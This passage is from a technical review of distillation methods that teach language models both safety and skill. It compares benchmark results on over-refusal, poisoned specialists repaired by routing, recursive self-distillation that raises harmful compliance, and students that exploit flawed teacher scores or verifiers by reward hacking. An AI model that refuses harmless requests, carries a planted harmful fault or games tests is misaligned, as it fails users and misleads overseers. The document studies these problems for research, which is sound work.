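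They also tested whether the data or the teacher caused the narrowing:

| Teacher and prompts | BeaverTails-V safety | BeaverTails-V helpfulness | VLGuard safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 50.00 | 50.00 | 70.40 |
| Original teacher, principles on all safety prompts | 66.89 | 21.38 | 93.40 |
| Original teacher, principles removed from 15% of them | 65.70 | 22.24 | 92.60 |
| Calibrated teacher, same prompts as the row above | 77.76 | 81.29 | 81.10 |
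| Calibrated teacher with principles, original model without | 49.75 | 46.90 | 75.50 |

Removing principles from 15% of the prompts barely changed helpfulness, while changing the teacher raised it by 59 points. Wen and colleagues conclude that the teacher is the main cause. Their evidence for the teacher's effect is strong, but changing 15% of the prompts is a weak test of the data's effect. In the last row, the student acquired neither the calibrated teacher's safety nor its helpfulness, which is a warning for anyone who plans to route prompts between a safety teacher and a general one.

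Calibration also lowered the VLGuard safety score from 92.60 to 81.10, though it stayed above the original model's. The helpfulness figures may be somewhat inflated, because the two judges, Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5.4, also wrote some of the answers used to train the teacher.

One of the paper's examples suggests that some excess caution remained. A user asked whether an object in a picture could promote illegal drug use. The original model correctly identified an anarchy symbol and answered no. The student of the uncalibrated teacher said it couldn't help, then explained that the symbol had nothing to do with drugs. The student of the calibrated teacher failed to recognise the symbol, advised the user not to touch or taste it, and listed emergency helplines. Wen and colleagues count this longer answer as an improvement, but it still seems too cautious.

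### Teaching only the safety-relevant tokens

A narrower lesson might avoid some of these side effects. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, trained reasoning models on about 2% of the tokens they wrote. The teacher was again a copy of the student, this time with a hint that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. At each position, EOPSA compares the student's likeliest next word with the teacher's and keeps three kinds of difference:

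- **Pivots**, where the teacher turns away from the task with a word such as "But" or "Wait" and the student does not.
- **Changes of intent**, such as from "make" to "check".
- **Risk words**, such as "illegal" or "dangerous", from either model.

A language model compiles the word lists before training. The filter discards most of the disagreement between teacher and student. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence, but 71% of those tokens reflected differences in style or grammar unrelated to safety.

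EOPSA also limits how much the student writes. Periodically, the teacher takes over unfinished responses to harmful requests, and the researchers measure how often it finishes them safely. Of three possible lengths, training uses the longest at which the teacher succeeds at least 75% of the time. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this length grew from 128 tokens to 1,024 after 50 steps.

The table compares EOPSA with distillation on all tokens. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely, the share of harmless requests that it refused or hedged on, and its average reasoning score.

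| Model | Original | All tokens | EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.41 / 0.20 / 62.79 | 83.48 / 6.80 / 60.49 | 91.15 / 6.20 / 61.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.37 / 1.20 / 74.65 | 94.18 / 4.02 / 73.92 | 98.08 / 6.22 / 74.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.17 / 1.40 / 66.66 | 75.63 / 5.40 / 66.07 | 96.14 / 14.60 / 66.71 |

EOPSA preserved reasoning well. The smallest model lost about one point, and the other two stayed within 0.4 points of their starting scores. It was much less successful at preventing over-refusal. On the 7-billion-parameter model, false refusals rose to 14.60%, nearly three times the rate with all tokens, though safety also rose much further. This makes sense because a model that wrongly refuses a harmless request uses the same pivots and risk words as one that rightly refuses a harmful request. The filter can separate safety from style, but the words alone do not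 show whether a refusal is justified.

*SafeSteer* (2026) also restricts distillation to safety-critical tokens. Its teacher is the base model with a steering vector instead of a hint, and training needs only 100 examples. The paper reports little loss of general ability, but the method depends on the base model already being able to refuse, and it has not been tested on larger models.

### When the student updates its teacher

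In one experiment, Liu and colleagues let the student influence the teacher. Every 100 steps, they replaced the teacher's weights with the student's and kept the hint. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on all tokens, with no limit based on the teacher's success rate. Safety rose from 83.48% with a fixed teacher to 91.61%, but the reasoning score fell from 60.49 to 55.44. They did not report over-refusal for this experiment.

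This may happen because each refresh of the teacher adds the hint's effect again, including any shift in style that harms reasoning. Suppose the hint adds $h(a)$ to the log-probability of each token $a$. The first teacher's log-probabilities are then $\ln\pi_0+h$, up to a constant. If the student learns to match that teacher and becomes the new one, the same hint gives roughly $\ln\pi_0+2h$. This calculation shows only the tendency, because the hint's real effect would change as the model changed.

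The refresh is a limited form of two-way influence, because the student had no separate objective to pass on. In the three-action example, the competence policy's reward pulled the safety policy back toward solving the task. Nothing here had that effect, so the result is better evidence about repeated self-imitation than about an exchange between specialists. The extra safety also didn't require a refresh, since EOPSA reached 91.15% with a fixed teacher and a reasoning score of 61.73.

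### Why over-refusal might transfer easily

Refusals are short and often depend on the first few words, so a student can probably copy the behaviour from a few tokens. The same refusal also fits almost any prompt, unlike the solution to a maths problem. Learning when to refuse is harder, and a student that learns this only roughly will refuse too often.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this explanation by comparing a 600-million-parameter model with a copy given safety instructions, using 500 harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two peaked in the first ten tokens of the response and faded after about 30. It was especially large at openings such as "Sure" and "Here". The paper did not measure harmless requests in the same way, so the link to over-refusal is still an inference.

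For example, suppose a student begins its response with a refusal on 10% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. If training adds 5 to the log-odds of refusing on every request, the rates become 94% and 13%. The student is much safer but also refuses many more harmless requests, and it is no better at telling the two kinds apart.

However, refusal does not depend entirely on how the response opens. Fu and colleagues tested an attack that forces the model to begin with an unsafe answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, the attack succeeded 37.3% of the time before distillation and never afterwards, so the student had also learned to stop after an unsafe opening.

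Fu and colleagues tried to prevent over-refusal by giving the teacher a different instruction on harmless prompts, one that encouraged helpful answers. Even so, Qwen3-1.7B's refusal rate on the harmless prompts in WildBenign rose from 0% to 20.79%. On XSTest, it rose only from 0.40% to 2.93%, so a developer who checked XSTest alone would have missed most of the problem.

Off-policy training also causes over-refusal. An off-policy method that used the same source of prompts produced fewer WildBenign refusals than on-policy training did on Qwen3-1.7B, at 7.62%, but more on the other four models. Averaged over all five models, the refusal rate was 0.3% before training, 11.3% after on-policy training and 17.7% after off-policy training.

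### Telling a boundary from general caution

The log-odds example suggests a rough test of how well a student learned where the boundary lies. If it had only become more cautious in general, the log-odds of a safe response to harmful requests and of a refusal to harmless ones should rise by about the same amount. If it had learned the boundary, the first should rise much more than the second. Applied to EOPSA's published averages, the test gives these increases:

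| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9 | 1.7 |

Four of the five models learned something about the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and the two largest seem to have separated them best. Every model also became more cautious in general. Even the 32-billion-parameter model refused or hedged on 7.4% of harmless requests, up from 1.4%. The figure for the smallest model is unreliable because its starting rate of 0.20% amounts to one response in 500. The test is also crude, since a model can handle a harmful request safely without refusing it.

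Some evidence suggests that a better teacher can improve safety without adding caution. Fu and colleagues tried safety instructions of different strengths on three models and measured how often each instruction turned the teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones. Students of the more effective teachers were less harmful, with no matching rise in over-refusal. Wen and colleagues' calibrated teacher improved both safety and helpfulness over the original model, although it was less safe on VLGuard than the narrow teacher. Excess caution therefore does not seem inevitable when learning from a safety teacher, but none of these methods removed it reliably.

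## Choosing which teacher to copy, and when

A developer who wants a student to learn the skills of both a competence teacher and a safety teacher, without their faults, needs a rule for when the student should copy each one. OPCoD's gate is one such rule, but it admits or excludes a whole model based on its test scores. Other methods apply a rule to each prompt, response or token. The loosest uses only the type of prompt, and the strictest checks every response against a ranked list of goals. All the experiments below used one-way distillation.

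### Routing by type of prompt

The simplest rule is to give each teacher its own kind of prompt. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a medical model whose developers assigned risk-assessment examples to a guardrail teacher and the other examples to six capability experts.

Routing-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD) is a more revealing case because it deliberately uses a faulty teacher. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) studies specialists whose training data included harmful examples planted by a malicious supplier. Such a specialist learns its task but also answers dangerous requests. To repair it, ROPD trains a copy of it as the student, using two frozen teachers. The original, aligned model supervises the student on harmful prompts, and the compromised specialist supervises it on task prompts.

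The loss is a forward KL over the teacher's 50 most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped into one category. Despite the method's name, its published algorithm trains on stored examples instead of text the student generates, so its results are evidence about off-policy distillation.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on writing database queries in SQL. The SQL score is the share of queries that exactly match the reference answer.

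| Model | Harmful requests answered | SQL score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.6% | 0.000 |
| Compromised specialist | 61.9% | 0.603 |
| ROPD | 20.1% | 0.607 |
| ROPD with a clean task teacher | 25.3% | 0.692 |
| Safety teacher alone | 23.0% | 0.563 |

ROPD removed nearly all of the added harmful behaviour and kept the skill. In the same setting, models repaired with four earlier methods still answered between 21.9% and 50.1% of harmful requests. ROPD also brought Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B close to their original rates.

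Most of the repair came from the safety teacher, since harmful answers fell to 23.0% without any task teacher. Guo and colleagues also tried a task teacher that had never seen the harmful examples. The student learned SQL better from it but was no safer. With 700 test prompts, differences of a few points between these versions may be partly due to chance, but nothing in these results suggests that the compromised teacher passed on harmful behavior through SQL.

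To route a prompt, the developer must know what type it is. ROPD labels each example by the data set it came from, but some prompts are both a task and a hazard, such as a request for a query that would expose private records. If such a prompt is labeled as a task, the compromised specialist supervises it. This rule would also miss reward hacking, as would a mixture-of-experts router, because reward hacking happens on ordinary programming tasks.

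The repair also depended on the prompt format, meaning the markers and standing instructions around a request. When Guo and colleagues repaired the model in the same format it had learned the fault in, harmful answers in that format fell to 1.8%. When they used a different format, 26.0% remained, even with their largest data set.

Having a safety teacher supervise only some tokens may also limit over-refusal in the student. In *SafeSteer*, the teacher supervises only safety-critical tokens. It refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students did not over-refuse on them. These were everyday instructions, so the result is weaker evidence about harmless requests that look dangerous.

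The teacher for harmful prompts should probably stay fixed, but in mutual distillation the safety specialist changes during training. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), a model repeatedly learned from a copy of itself that had a harmless phrase added to its context. Off-policy training raised the compliance rate of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on a set of harmful prompts from 26% to 94%, even though no teacher in the loop was malicious at the start. On-policy training had a smaller but still large effect.

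### Why the compromised teacher did little harm

ROPD's success seems to conflict with the finding by Askin and colleagues that misalignment passes to students through harmless prompts, even maths problems. One difference is that ROPD's student starts as the compromised specialist, so on SQL prompts it initially matches its task teacher exactly and the loss is zero. The task teacher has nothing new to pass on and mainly preserves the skill. The experiment therefore tests whether distillation can remove a fault, not whether a clean student would acquire one.

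The other difference is that ROPD's student also trains on harmful prompts with an aligned teacher. The quadratic approximation that Liu and colleagues used for multi-teacher distillation shows why this matters. Let $x$ be the student's position along the direction in which the harmful training moved the specialist, with 0 for the original model and 1 for the compromised one. Let $w$ be the weight on each type of prompt, and $f$ how strongly the model's outputs on those prompts respond to a move in this direction. Minimising $\tfrac12 w_{\text{task}}f_{\text{task}}(x-1)^2+\tfrac12 w_{\text{harm}}f_{\text{harm}}x^2$ gives

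$$x^*=\frac{w_{\text{task}}\,f_{\text{task}}}{w_{\text{task}}\,f_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{harm}}\,f_{\text{harm}}}.$$

Suppose SQL outputs are a twentieth as sensitive as outputs on harmful prompts. With equal weights, the student ends up 5% of the way to the compromised model. With five times as much weight on SQL, it ends up 20% of the way. Without harmful prompts, the student picks up the fault slowly from SQL or maths, but it still ends up all the way at the compromised model ($x^*=1$) for any sensitivity above zero, because there is no training on harmful prompts to counteract it.

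On this account, a compromised task teacher is tolerable as long as an aligned teacher supervises the student on prompts that expose the fault. A fault that those prompts do not expose has a small $f_{\text{harm}}$ and could survive. Guo and colleagues drew their training and test prompts for harmfulness from the same data set, so they could have missed the subtler bad advice that Askin and colleagues measured. A direct test of whether a student imports the fault would have a clean student learn SQL from the compromised specialist, with and without the aligned teacher.

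### How a student exploits its teacher's scores

Even a well-chosen teacher can give misleading scores, and a student can exploit them like any other flawed reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* describes a case in which a 4-billion-parameter teacher taught maths to a 1.7-billion-parameter base model.

| Model | Correct answers | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive responses |
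|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student became slightly more accurate but almost never ended its responses. Its loss converged as smoothly as in a successful run, so the optimiser was working properly on a bad target. The problem was detectable before training because the untrained student's responses that the teacher scored highest were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct.

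The teacher rarely writes repetitive text itself, but once a passage has started to repeat, another repetition is probably the most likely continuation, so the teacher gives it a high probability. Similarly, a safety specialist that never cheats might still give high scores to the second half of a hack that a student has begun, because it is the natural way to finish the code. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the possibility makes the absence of cheating in a teacher's own output weak evidence about how it will score a student.

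In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed two ways that students exploit length when training averages the scores over a response. The first is padding. A wrong solution of 1,000 tokens that averages −0.2 per token improves to −0.02 if the student adds 9,000 filler tokens that score zero. The second is stopping early. If a stock opening scores well and the reasoning after it scores badly, the student gets the best average by writing only the opening. Long answers dominated MOPD in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Averaging over each response prevents this, but it also lets students gain from padding and stopping early.

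They also propose checking the teacher by subtracting its average score for wrong responses from its average score for correct ones. The result should be positive. In a comparison of four teachers for one small student, the most capable teacher had a persistently negative result and was the least effective. It became the better choice on most tests when the student was more capable. Developers can run this check only when they can identify correct responses without relying on the teacher.

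Simple remedies help. In *Gains and Collapse*, excluding responses that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the responses remained. Starting from a fine-tuned student, which rarely wrote repetitive text, avoided the collapse. Wang and colleagues capped the size of each token's score, which raised the average from 26.7 to 28.1 with their stronger teacher.

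However, limiting scores could weaken a safety teacher's effect. If the teacher opens with "Sorry" 98% of the time and the student does so 1% of the time, that token's score is $\ln(0.98/0.01)\approx4.6$. A limit of 1 would remove more than three quarters of the correction at the token that determines whether the student refuses.

### Checking scores against outcomes

A stricter rule accepts a teacher's score only if it agrees with the outcome. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, call this reward-aligned distillation. For each response, they average the teacher's per-token scores to get $G$, which is positive if the teacher finds the response likelier than the student does. A verifier then sets $R=1$ for a correct answer and $R=0$ for a wrong one. Training keeps the response only if

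$$(2R-1)\,G\ge 0.$$

The student thus moves toward correct responses and away from wrong ones, and training discards the rest. This raised average scores over ordinary on-policy distillation by 4.9 to 5.2 points in three maths experiments and by 3.9 points in one code experiment. It added little training time because it reuses responses and probabilities that distillation already needs.

The filter discarded 48.6% of responses in one maths experiment and 68.2% in another. Most of these must have been correct, because $G$ was negative for about 94% and 92% of all responses, so wrong answers with a positive $G$ could make up at most 6% and 8%. The student therefore learned largely from wrong answers that the teacher also scored negatively. Discarding only the correct responses with negative scores raised the average from 44.3 to 45.3, discarding only the wrong ones with positive scores raised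 it to 45.8, and discarding both raised it to 49.4.

How much the outcome matters is unsettled. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement with a verifier had little effect on distillation. Its experiments used different training signals and mostly different models, so both results may be right.

For a hacking teacher, the filter is only as good as the verifier. Suppose a competence specialist that exploits flawed tests scores a student's programming solutions. Its scores would tend to be positive for exploits and negative for honest work, with these results:

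| Student's response | Verifier | Teacher's score | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | Pass | Negative | Discards it |
| Exploit that fools the verifier | Pass | Positive | Makes it likelier |
| Exploit that the verifier catches | Fail | Positive | Discards it |
| Honest but wrong attempt | Fail | Negative | Makes it less likely |

If the verifier is the same flawed test the specialist learned to hack, the filter removes honest solutions and keeps the exploits. A better verifier stops the teacher from reinforcing the exploit, but the student isn't penalized for it unless the developer adds a penalty.

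An outcome check also misses any trait that doesn't change the answer. Tang and Yen's students became more willing to accept harm to people after learning only from correct answers to unrelated questions, so a correctness check would have passed every example. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, report that methods designed to transfer only capabilities preserved the gains of standard distillation and substantially reduced the transfer of an animal preference, their stand-in for misalignment. Actual misalignment may behave differently from a preference for an animal.

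### Asking the other teachers

Other specialists can provide a check when there is no reliable verifier. Lin and colleagues base their method, Consensus MOPD, on their finding that the size of a teacher's score hardly matters. Giving each token +1 if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and −1 if lower, worked about as well as the usual KL loss. In one experiment, training on less than 1.5% of tokens was enough, provided the teacher assigned those tokens a much higher probability than the student did.

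In Consensus MOPD, all the teachers score every token. If they all give it a higher probability than the student does, the token gets +1, and if they all give it a lower probability, it gets −1. If they disagree, the student follows the teacher for that domain, unless another teacher opposes the move and its probability differs from the student's by a factor of more than about 2.2, in which case the token gets 0.

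With one maths and one code teacher, this raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 64.2 to 65.4 and on three code benchmarks from 55.8 to 58.3. The maths gain is about what Lin and colleagues got from switching to +1 and −1 with a single teacher, so consensus may not explain it. A version in which any opposition blocked an update eventually gave no signal on more than 90% of tokens, and only matched ordinary MOPD.

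A veto of this kind could slow the spread of a hack but would not remove it. In the three-action example, suppose the competence policy is the assigned teacher on the programming prompt and the safety policy can veto. An undecided student that follows the rule in small steps ends up exploiting the test about 42% of the time, compared with 71% if it copied the competence policy alone. The veto blocks the push toward the exploit, but the exploit still gains some probability because the rule discourages the other two actions. A student that starts as a copy of the competence policy does not change, because it already matches its assigned teacher and the safety policy can only block changes.

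Cross-teacher guarding, the method in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, adjusts the strength of each lesson instead of blocking it. It compares the assigned teacher and another teacher with a frozen reference model. If $\ell^{\text{r}}_t$, $\ell^{\text{a}}_t$ and $\ell^{\text{ref}}_t$ are the log-probabilities that these three models give to a token, the agreement score is

$$s_t=\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell^{\text{r}}_t-\ell^{\text{ref}}_t}{\tau}\Big)\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell^{\text{a}}_t-\ell^{\text{ref}}_t}{\tau}\Big),$$

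where $\tau$ sets how quickly the score saturates. It is positive when both teachers depart from the reference in the same direction, and the lesson then gets more weight. When they depart in opposite directions, the lesson gets less. The method also computes the update that the other teacher would have made on the same text, and removes part of any component of the real update that opposes it.

Guarding made the most difference when medicine was one of the domains. A 4-billion-parameter student started at 41.0% on medical questions, and ordinary MOPD with maths and medical teachers lowered this to 39.5%. With guarding it reached 48.2%, and its maths score rose too. Using either half of the method alone gave nearly the same medical score.

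Strong disagreement between teachers was rare in Open-MOPD, but here it was a useful warning that their updates might conflict. Among batches of medical responses, the two teachers' updates conflicted in 46% of those where the teachers disagreed least and 76% of those where they disagreed most.

Both methods require every teacher's probabilities on every response, and guarding also requires the reference model's. Neither method checks which answer is right, so both can fail when the teachers share a fault. If two specialists learned to hack similar graders, they would depart from the reference in the same direction, and guarding would reinforce the hacking. A safety specialist provides a more independent check, but only on behaviour it has learned to avoid. It might also assign too little probability to harmless code that resembles an attack, which would weaken useful training signals.

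### Ranking the objectives

Agreement treats the teachers more or less as equals, but a developer may not want to trade safety for a little more skill. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) rank the objectives strictly by importance. The method checks each response the student writes against the objectives in that order, and the student copies the teacher for the first one the response fails. If an answer is wrong, the student copies the teacher for correctness, however concise the answer is. If the response passes every check, the student copies itself, so that response doesn't change the student.

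A lower-ranked teacher could still undo what a higher-ranked one taught. To limit this, the method treats each teacher's correction at a token as a vector with one entry for every possible next token. It then removes any part of the chosen teacher's correction that points against the corrections of higher-ranked teachers. This is a local fix and does not guarantee that performance on the higher-ranked objective will not decline.

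Jang and colleagues tested this on maths with a 30-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of the best specialist's gain that each method retained with four specialists. The objectives decrease in importance from left to right.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked routing with projection | 90.6% | 88.6% | −6.8% | −2.4% | 28.0% |
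| Ranked routing alone | 54.0% | 69.5% | −18.4% | 4.3% | 39.7% |
| Random routing | −53.7% | −2.0% | −39.6% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| RL with other rewards conditional on accuracy | 57.1% | 55.7% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 25.2% |

The full method protected the top two objectives best, but it gave up some performance on the middle two. These percentages make the differences look larger than they are, because the best specialist was only about four points more accurate than the base model. Adding projection to ranked routing therefore raised accuracy by about 1.5 points. The four-specialist results also come from single training runs.

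With two specialists as teachers, the student kept all of the capability specialist's gains and 46.9% of the conciseness specialist's. The conciseness teacher added little, because the capability specialist already had 39.2% of the conciseness specialist's gain. An unranked alternative, RL with equal weight on accuracy, reasoning quality and conciseness, did much worse. It cut the average response from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, but accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%.

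None of these objectives was safety. If a developer ranked safety first and task success second, a refusal of a harmless programming request would pass the safety check and fail the task check. The competence teacher would then supervise it, which is the right correction for over-refusal. But the competence teacher would also supervise a proper refusal of a dangerous request, unless the task check counted that refusal as a success. It would then push the student toward complying, and only the projection would counteract that push.

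The method needs a usable score for every objective on every response, which is more than any of the looser rules require. An exploit that passes all the checks would leave the student unchanged, whereas reward-aligned distillation with a hacking teacher would reinforce it. Errors in the top check do more harm. If a safety judge wrongly flagged harmless answers, the safety teacher would supervise them and could teach the student to refuse. Jang and colleagues also warn that strict ranking can leave lower-ranked teachers with few responses to supervise, so a student that kept failing the safety check would learn little from the competence specialist.
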